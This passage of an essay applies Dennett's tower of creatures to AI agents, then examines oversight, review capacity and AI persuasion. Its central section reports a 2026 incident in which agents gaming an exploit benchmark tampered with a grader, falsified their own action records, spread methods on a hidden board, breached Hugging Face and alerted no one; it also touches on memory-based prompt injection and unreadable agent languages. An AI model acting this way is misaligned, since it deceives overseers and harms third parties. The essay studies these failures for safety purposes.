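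Astra also made its own mind tools during the games. It recorded positions and plans in a compact notation resembling algebra, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for fighting and for predicting where patrols would move. Another program compared these predictions with what happened. Astra had built a Popperian tester and a way to check its accuracy, though it used programming methods that people had invented.

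### Whether the agent or its user is the Gregorian creature

The most obvious reading is that the agent is Gregorian, since it generates candidates from inherited words and tests them with inherited checks. Like scissors, a good skill lets its user do more than it could alone. In SkillsBench, a weaker model with human-written skills (MiniMax M2.7, at 34.9%) slightly outperformed a stronger one without them (GLM 5.1, at 32.7%). Jiang and colleagues also examined records of how agents used skills. In 65.7% of cases the skill kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and in only 4.5% did it mainly supply missing facts. The skills mostly gave the agents methods, which is what Gregory thought mind tools provide.

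The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in a 2025 article in *Science* that a large language model is a cultural and social technology, comparable to writing, print or a library, and shouldn't be thought of as an intelligent agent. Farrell explains the reasoning in a Programmable Mutter post, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Human culture stores what people have learned by experimenting with the world. A model summarises and recombines that store, but can't learn anything new from the world because it has no direct contact with it. If so, the model is a tool, like the pair of scissors, and the Gregorian creature is the person who uses it.

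The argument relies on the claim that children are better than language models at discovering new causal relationships. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this ability. A year after Farrell's post, Astra, running with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Still, it is now hard to maintain that such systems cannot learn by experiment at all.

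Astra still depends on human culture for its concepts and methods, as Farrell and his colleagues could point out. But Gregorian creatures depend on culture by definition, so this doesn't settle whether Astra is a creature or a tool. A more useful test is whether it chooses its own tools, which a simple tool like a pair of scissors doesn't do. An agent that reads a list of skills, opens one and ignores the rest is choosing its tools, whereas a model that only answers a question is closer to being a tool itself. The cultural-technology view therefore seems stronger for models than for the agents built around them.

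Farrell also describes other ways to think of models as part of culture. Interactionists, who follow the anthropologist Dan Sperber, emphasise how people interpret what a model writes. They also disagree with Dennett, because they doubt that ideas spread by anything as neat as Darwinian selection. They think people reshape ideas to fit the expectations of the human mind, and that we may fail to question a model's errors because they sound so plausible. The structuralist Leif Weatherby thinks language is a system with its own properties, and that a model can produce culture without intelligence or contact with the world. On either view, it matters less which part of the system we call the creature.

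Some philosophers deny that these systems are agents in the ordinary sense, which would also exclude them from Dennett's tower of creatures. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) draw on embodied theories of mind to argue that an autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its environment. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They call it a "library-that-talks", though they think it can change human agency more deeply than earlier tools did.

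External memory weakens this case a little. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model isn't even affected by its own activity, but an agent that saves skills is, because those skills change what it does later. Voyager also chose its own tasks, although its designers had given it the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. But no agent described here maintains itself as an organism does. If only things that maintain themselves in this way belong on the tower, then none of these agents belongs there, and neither do Winfield's robots.

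Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object on different grounds. They argue that we should be able to distinguish an agent from its surroundings and recognise it as the same one later, and that language-model agents make this difficult even with memory and tools. The underlying model keeps no record between requests, so any continuity depends on the text fed back to it. Its answers also vary by chance, and small changes of wording can alter its behaviour.

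Astra's results support them. At low effort, the same weights scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other, so it makes little sense to ask how good "Astra" is at these games without naming the harness. An agent's habits can also move to another agent along with its files, as happened when AutoGPT received Voyager's library. Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before and after releasing it, but they do not oppose using such agents.

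### Competence without comprehension

Imperfect understanding of its tools doesn't alone stop an agent from being Gregorian, since people also use words and tools they only partly understand. Dennett gave little weight to the objection that a Gregorian creature must understand its tools. In his last fifteen years he often wrote of "competence without comprehension", meaning that evolution and computers can do things well without understanding what they do. Termites build elaborate mounds without a plan, and a calculator adds without knowing what a number is. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of such competences.

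Before Dennett died in April 2024, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on his writings and asked him and the model the same ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer to each question from a set of five, four of which the model had written. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Dennett thought most of the model's answers were pretty good and a few were nonsense.

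Dennett was more worried about how people would respond to such systems than about how to classify them. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, "The Problem With Counterfeit People", he argued that machines that pass for human would destroy the trust that societies depend on. He wanted the law to punish people who make or distribute them, as it does with counterfeit money.

### How the floor depends on what we call the creature

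Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what we are classifying. The table lists four candidates, from a model's frozen weights to a group of agents that share their work.

| The creature | Darwinian: fixed until the next version | Skinnerian: repeats what was rewarded | Popperian, lenient | Popperian, strict | Gregorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Yes | Only during training | Yes | Unclear | No, though made from culture |
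| One session | No | Weakly | Yes | If its forecasts decide the action | Yes, it borrows tools |
| Agent with lasting memory | No | Yes, if it saves what worked | Yes | If its forecasts decide the action | Yes, and it can add to its tools |
| Group of agents | No | Yes, if members share what worked | Yes | If one member's forecast can stop another's action | Yes, if members improve what they share |

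The weights meet the lenient criterion because training has given them information about the world that affects which actions they favour. Dennett counted such information, when inherited, in his discussion of infants who refuse to crawl over a visible drop. The strict criterion is harder to apply, since a network may or may not use its knowledge to compare consequences before it produces a word.

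The second row is qualified with "weakly" because Kwon and colleagues found that, within a session, the models they tested learned more from seeing their earlier attempts than from the rewards attached to them. But an agent with lasting memory can select among saved files, keeping the procedures that passed a test and discarding the rest. Successful actions then become more common in later sessions, as the law of effect requires, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

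Lasting memory alone does not make an agent more Popperian by the strict standard. An agent that loads the invoice program and runs it acts from habit, even if it worked out the procedure carefully the first time. Within a single session, an agent can be Gregorian while hardly being Skinnerian, so, like the robots, it can skip a floor of the tower.

Farrell and his colleagues would want a fifth row for a person using a model. That combination would qualify for every floor above the first, but so would the person alone. People who disagree about whether AI has reached the fourth floor may have different rows of the table in mind. The cultural-technology view describes the first row well, and most systems that companies now sell as agents belong in the second or third.

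### What tools and memory add to risk

When a chatbot suggests a bad idea, the person reading it can reject it before anything happens. Once a harness turns the model's words into commands, the same idea can delete a file or send a payment, so part of the testing takes place in the world. Tools can also provide some protection. Astra's patrol program let it predict the results of moves before making them, and its code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment. ARC Prize reports no evidence that Astra tried to break out. But tools that let an agent act on more things also increase the damage it can do when its judgement fails.

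Memory changes how an agent's mistakes are distributed. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of misreading the dates each time it writes an invoice program from scratch. Over 24 monthly sessions without memory, it has a 71% chance of making the mistake at least once, and the expected number of bad months is 1.2. If it saves its first program and reuses it every month, the expected number is still 1.2, but it has a 95% chance of no bad months and a 5% chance of 24. Most companies will see no errors, while a few will have two years of wrong records. The error is also harder to notice because there are no correct months to compare with the wrong ones.

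An attacker could also plant a mistake by hiding instructions in the web pages and emails an agent reads. Without lasting memory, the attack has to succeed again in every session. If the agent copies the instructions into its notes, one success may be enough, and in later sessions the instructions will look like something the agent learned for itself.

Skills from strangers carry a similar risk, and Li and colleagues counted about two million publicly available skills in 2026. Agents aren't very selective about which ones they use. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, agents had a pool of 100 skills, and only 3.3% of the skills they used were the intended ones. The agents' success rate held steady, so someone watching the results probably wouldn't have noticed.

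Stating a skill's limits may make an agent slightly harder to attack. In *When Not to Imitate*, skills that included warning signs and conditions for use lowered the success rate of attacks by 4.6% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions. However, an attacker who writes a skill could state false conditions.

An agent's abilities can also change after its developers finish testing the model. Tao and colleagues raised a pass rate from 45.5% to 60.7% by changing only the skills. An evaluator who ran Astra at low effort in the standard harness would have concluded that it could barely play ARC-AGI-3, although the same weights could nearly master it. If evaluators made the same error when testing for dangerous abilities, a company might release a model that becomes dangerous when a customer adds a better harness. Developers therefore need to test the model with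 its harness and memory, and test again when either changes substantially.

Systems that improve their own skills make this more pressing. In Skill∞, the procedure for revising skills is itself a skill that the system can rewrite. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of the system's reach, as the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine had tried to do. They also had the reviewer check that each new version of the procedure still included a review.

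One clear safety advantage of external memory is that people can usually read it. If someone at the company corrects the date format in the invoice skill, every later session will use the corrected version. No comparable repair is possible in a model's weights. This advantage is lost when the harness stores the memory in a form that only the provider can read, as the harness behind Astra's higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. Astra scored lower in the standard harness, where anyone could read the notes it carried forward.

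## The agents that shared a message board in July 2026

Most of the agents described so far learned from their own files or from skills that people gave them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI learned from one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

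Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. One is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for six days. The other is a technical report by OpenAI.

### The task and the motive

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. According to its instructions, any other approach would fail. METR found no agent that considered the attack on Hugging Face part of its task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the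 models' full abilities.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed honestly, some of which had several days to keep trying, looked for ways to cheat.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to deceive or tamper with the grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

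The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. The main goal concerned the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR had no time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since records of earlier attempts could contain both solutions and clues about the grader.

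### From a note to an attack

The agents began leaving messages before the July test. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking for the file. It left the note in Artifactory, a shared service that agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Heavy use by agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests the next day.

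By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service. That night, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas, which became the first message on the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. The next morning, a newly started agent with the same task and a larger budget asked the first agent for its notes. The new agent received a file of findings and later coordinated the work of hundreds of others.

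On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. After another agent reproduced this and posted the result, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, one agent could run its own code on Hugging Face's systems, and others used this to reach further into them. They eventually downloaded four private code repositories.

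Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

### Pooling and improving

All these agents used words and software that people had invented, so they were Gregorian in the sense that any agent with tools is. It is harder to say whether they also had a culture of their own. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes cumulative culture as a cycle of variation, selection and inheritance that keeps useful innovations from being lost. Pooling results requires less. If ten agents each look up a different telephone number and post it, everyone gains nine numbers, but nobody has improved on anybody else's work. In cumulative culture, someone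 takes up a method and improves it, and others then adopt the better version.

Much of the activity on the board was pooling. Hundreds of agents could use the Hugging Face credentials, for example, but had no reason to improve them. Agents also pooled warnings. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to test whether an action would reset its environment, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were telling everyone not to try it. The agents that listened avoided a fatal action they had never performed, as the Gregorian creature with ten possible actions did.

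The best evidence of improvement comes from a method for falsifying parts of the record of an agent's own actions. At least three agents seem to have managed this alone, but their methods didn't spread. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent succeeded and posted files that let others repeat it. At least 30 agents had done so by the end of the day. Their version could only add false text to the record, and they divided up the work of overcoming this and other limits. Two days later, an agent announced a version that replaced the true text. More flexible versions followed within hours, and other agents copied and tested these too. METR found falsified entries, all of them small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

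Conventions for organising the board also spread. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and a few others took it up. The next day, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox and decided in its written reasoning to adopt "this new convention", and its own mailbox collected 124 entries.

On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 did so that day, and a later group of agents adopted the practice when they rediscovered the board. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

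Errors spread too, as Dennett had warned they could. In its notes, the first agent told its successor that the grader was strict about how an agent obtained the flag, and the successor organised large projects around this mistaken belief. The agents did correct some mistakes in public, as Dennett's scientists do. For example, when one suggested that memory shortages caused the resets, others reported resets without any shortage, and the idea lost support.

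| What spread | Adopted by others | Improved by later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials | Yes | No |
| Warning about a fatal action | Yes | No |
| Personal mailboxes | Yes, after two inventions | No clear case |
| Signed messages | Yes, including by a later group | Slight variations |
| Method for falsifying records | Yes, by about 7% of agents | Yes, over two days |
| Belief in a strict grader | Yes, widely | No, it remained uncorrected |

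I think the agents' learning was Gregorian and, in at least one case, cumulative, though only over a few steps. The agents reused one another's discoveries, adopted practices they had not tried before, and improved one method repeatedly.

### Copying or reinventing

The published evidence leaves some doubt about how much the agents learned from one another. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so they tended to have the same ideas. Two agents invented the mailbox within hours of each other, and a third could have invented it too. METR can show copying where an agent's reasoning refers to another's example, but it can't do this for every agent that used a mailbox. METR also does not trace whether the agent that improved the falsification method started from the earlier version. It probably did, since it solved a problem others had already identified.

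*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) avoids one source of this ambiguity. It studies small neural networks that develop conventions without training on human language, so they can't take a ready-made idea such as a mailbox from human text.

It is also unclear how much the board helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied, and METR says some of their coordination may have distracted them. Even so, METR believes they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. For example, an agent stops when it submits its work, so it can't see how the grader treats that work, but some agents about to finish left programs running that sent the others information about the grading. METR had no comparison group of agents working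 without a board, however.

The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They reconstructed the times of individual actions, and a few of their estimates may be wrong by hours. METR suggests that such errors might explain why the first three falsification methods seemed not to spread. Most of its evidence ends on 13 July, so it did not study how the later group used what it inherited.

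### A controlled test of inheritance

*Language and Experience* (2025) tested inheritance under controlled conditions. Its computer players learned ten games, each over ten generations. Each player had only two lives to learn the rules, then passed knowledge on to the next generation. Because a player could explore only a little, its knowledge was likely to be incomplete.

The first generation mastered two of the games, which left little to improve. Performance rose across generations in the other eight. Adjusted for differences between games, each later generation's normalised score was 0.44 to 0.57 higher than the first's.

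In some games, players had almost mastered the rules by the second generation, after a single handover. Games in which scores rose more gradually are better evidence of accumulation. In one game, players who knew the right rules could still lose, because a single wrong push could make it unwinnable.

The experiment gives clearer evidence than the message board because the researchers controlled who learned from whom. But rising scores alone don't show that ten players in succession do better than one player with twenty lives. Separating the benefit of inheritance from the benefit of more experience would require that comparison.

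Two other studies suggest what a group needs for its culture to accumulate. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents built lasting institutions and norms when pressure from their environment, limits on their thinking and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The agents at OpenAI had something like all three conditions in their impossible tasks, limited budgets and shared store of files. The system in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* kept a solution only if all the agents checking it agreed, and its groups made cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks. The message board had no such rule, which may help explain why the false belief about the grader lasted.

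### What transmission adds to risk

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a particular exploit. If the agents are isolated, about one of them will have it on average. If they share every discovery, all 1,200 will have it as long as at least one finds it, and the chance of that is 70%. Sharing therefore raises the expected number of agents with the exploit from about one to about 840. Real groups share less completely, but the Hugging Face credentials spread in much the same way.

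Stopping an agent doesn't remove its discoveries. The first agent on the board had already passed its findings to a successor with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Shutting down or retraining only the original agents would not have prevented this.

Training can pass on the habit of communicating as well. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this. The research model behind the July board had trained while the earlier board existed. The model retained what it had learned after the rebuild of Artifactory erased the agents' messages, and its agents were communicating again within about two days.

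Agents also took one another's behaviour as a reason to continue. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted one. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

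*GlossoGen* (2026) found that only sufficiently strong models could invent a new language, but that weaker models could learn it from them. If dangerous skills spread in the same way, testing a weaker model on its own would underestimate what it could do in a group with stronger ones.

### Reading the messages and closing the channel

People can read the messages that agents exchange, just as they can read an agent's saved notes. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly.

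Readable messages help only if someone reads them and acts. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The messages may also become harder to read. Many of those on the July board were strings of abbreviations that METR could understand only with the help of the agents' reasoning. *GlossoGen* warns that agents could develop languages that people cannot monitor.

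Developers can also close a shared channel, which cuts every agent off from it at once. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the service from the research environment. It then shut down the family of models involved. These measures went much further than the rebuild of 6 July, which had left agents with other ways to communicate through the same service. Agents had also exchanged files outside Artifactory, so closing one channel might not have been enough if the models had kept running. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist influence from messages sent through unverified channels.

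## Dennett's proposal that machines generate and people test

The agents on OpenAI's message board proposed an attack on Hugging Face, discussed it and carried it out, and none of them alerted a person. Five years earlier, Dennett had advised against building machines that could do all of this by themselves. He wanted machines to produce candidates and people to choose among them.

### A talk at the Santa Fe Institute

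Dennett made the proposal in March 2021 at a Santa Fe Institute workshop on intelligence. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarise his talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*. He defined intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". Competence without comprehension, such as an insect larva's, doesn't qualify. An intelligent agent has many rules of thumb and chooses wisely among them, because agents face problems that no single rule can solve. It can often apply a rule automatically, as long as it watches for signs that the rule is failing and switches to another when necessary.

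Dennett urged engineers not to build a machine that has many methods and can monitor and redirect itself, though his account seems to support building one. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody interferes, so it has a reason to secure its own autonomy and to withhold information from people who might interfere. He thought these motives would make such machines very hard to control. If machines only generate candidates and people evaluate them, people can still greatly extend their own abilities, with less risk.

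By Dennett's definition, this division of work leaves the intelligent part to people. But as he noted in 1974, a good generator leaves the chooser little to do except approve. As machines get better at generating, the people testing their output will find fewer faults and may be paying less attention when a serious one appears.

Separating proposing from acting is also harder than it was in 2021. A coding agent has to run programs to test whether its proposal works, and it may do so for hours before anyone sees a result. The attack on Hugging Face began at this stage, while OpenAI's agents were still working on their answers. People therefore need to control what a machine can do while it prepares a proposal, as well as what happens to the proposal afterwards.

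### Machines that seem human

Dennett saw a difficulty with his proposal, because a tester who thinks of a machine as a knowledgeable colleague may defer to it instead of checking its work. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons, which he called taking the intentional stance, and they can hardly resist treating anything that seems to be an agent the same way. He therefore advised designers not to aim for human likeness and to make the limitations of their systems clear.

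Two years later, when chatbots could pass for people, Dennett's warning in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* was much more severe and concerned the public as well as expert users. Wadler (2023) reprints part of the argument in a post with the same title. Dennett argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people would let powerful companies and governments control what citizens attend to by confusing them and exploiting their fears. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes his remark that it would be reassuring if the executives and technicians responsible risked life in prison.

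Citizens are testers too, since they choose among policies and politicians. In both the talk and the essay, Dennett worried that a machine could influence the people who were supposed to judge what it produced.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Dennett's division of labour works best when checking is easy and exact. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of computing on average.

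About 42% of the main results also have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For these results, it hardly matters how unreliable the generator is, because Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, however many proofs it checks and however convincing the accompanying text is.

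People still have to decide whether the formal statement captures the original problem, whether its assumptions are reasonable, and whether the result is new or important. A readable proof helps them judge these things. Axiom, a start-up, pairs each machine-checked proof with one written for people, and Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted some of its proofs.

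The other 58% of OpenAI's main results, more than 200 if each family has one, depend on human checking or on future formal versions. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports, and it revised 14 others. A company representative said about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Experts often need months or years to check a major result.

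Translating all the proofs into Lean would relieve much of this burden, but checking becomes easy only after a person or machine has done the translation, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes formalising a breakthrough as "essentially an entirely separate project".

### Code that people have to read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. When a machine writes the change and a person reviews it, this is the arrangement Dennett proposed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this arrangement at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

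| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, and the company's total volume rose to 3.1 times. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61. People did more reviewing in total, but most of the increase was approvals without comment. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

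Quality can fall faster than volume rises when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and receives 20 changes, two of them faulty. She spends an hour on each change and catches 80% of the faults, so on average 0.4 faults a week get through. If she receives 40 changes with the same share of faults, she can read 20 carefully but has to skim the rest, catching only 10% of their faults. An average of 2.2 faults a week then get through, more than five times as many. An automated reviewer would have to catch about 82% of those to bring the number back to 0.4, and it might miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

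He and colleagues found no such sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The automated reviewers may have worked well, or human comments may have caught fewer serious faults than people assume. But these measures do not capture defects that nobody has noticed, or code that has become hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which had unusually large AI budgets.

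He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The main problem seems to have been the number of changes rather than reviewers no longer caring about AI-written code.

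Evidence from open-source software supports the same conclusion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", contributors whose work shows strong signs of automation. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together were closed without explicit review.

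### Testers who can be persuaded

A reviewer with plenty of time may still make the wrong choice if the machine can argue for its candidate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

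The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

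The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell whether the claims were true. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that the persuader had made things up.

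These participants were not reviewing an AI's work, and a professional looking for faults would probably be more sceptical. Knowing more about the topic helped only a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. The studied AI's effect on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that would be too late to help a tester whose approval had already taken effect.

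The results support Dennett's fear of undue deference, but they don't fully support his remedy of making machines seem less human. Participants rated the restricted AI as more human-like than the unrestricted one, even though it was less persuasive, so seeming less human may not be enough to protect a machine's testers. Designers could also limit how much the machine says in favour of its candidates, or show testers the candidates without any argument. Showing no argument seems safer, because even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

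### Authors who turned down the machines' papers

Expert testers can also be very hard to impress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

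The authors rejected both papers, which received overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second trial on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

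Both agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. The reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They had a fairly good tester but lacked what Dennett considered the essence of intelligence, the ability to figure out what to do after a rejection. His division of labour would leave that decision to a person.

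The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Two papers are also a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Above all, the authors were exceptionally good testers, who had spent months on the same questions and could take days over a review. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

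### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares Dennett's view that we shouldn't build self-directed agents, but he would automate more of the testing. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability.

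Such a system could suggest hypotheses and experiments to human scientists, who would choose among them as Dennett recommended. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. It would estimate the probability that an action the agent proposed would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by people. It would then serve the same function as the inner environment in Dennett's 1974 paper, but from outside the agent whose actions it tests.

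Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only explains is safer than one that acts, because it has no goal that deception would serve. Its training would not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. To stop it from steering events through its predictions, people could ask it what would happen in a world where it did not exist. If asked for an election forecast this way, the system could not choose its answer for the effect on voters.

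The argument depends on whether training can produce a system without goals, which nobody has shown at the scale they have in mind. They acknowledge that agency could emerge unintentionally and suggest several ways to prevent it. People would also have to set the guardrail's risk limit according to how many actions the agent will take and how bad each one could be. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of harm, an agent that takes a million actions just under the limit could cause nearly 100 harmful events.

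### Whether people can keep up

The most practical objection to Dennett's proposal is that a machine that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. At the Santa Fe workshop, David Wolpert warned that communities of AI systems could operate on very different time scales from people, and mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. As machines produce results faster, human review also takes up a larger share of the total time. OpenAI's model produced a typical mathematical result with about three hours of computing, but an expert may need weeks to check it, which gives companies under competitive pressure a reason to skip the check.

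People could follow Dennett's proposal without reading everything, by saving their attention for decisions that are hard to reverse and letting automatic tests handle the rest. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of review, decide in advance which changes can go without a human reviewer, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. This approach won't help where every decision is both urgent and dangerous, but a guardrail like Bengio's might be fast enough there, if it works.

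Legal liability would also reduce what companies save by skipping the human test, because they would have to pay for the harm their machines caused. Penalties like those Dennett wanted for makers of counterfeit people could apply to companies that let machines act without adequate review.

### Who decides what people get to choose from

People who choose among a machine's candidates may have less control than they think. Suppose a town asks an AI for three bus routes and all three avoid the hospital. The council can pick any of them, but the AI has already settled the more important question of whether the bus goes past the hospital. If the AI rejects options internally, it may leave no record that it considered such a route.

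A machine can also choose its candidates for their effect on the tester, so neither the machine nor its owner would need to overrule anyone. *Artificial Influence (2023)* points out that AI can write many responses and present only the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

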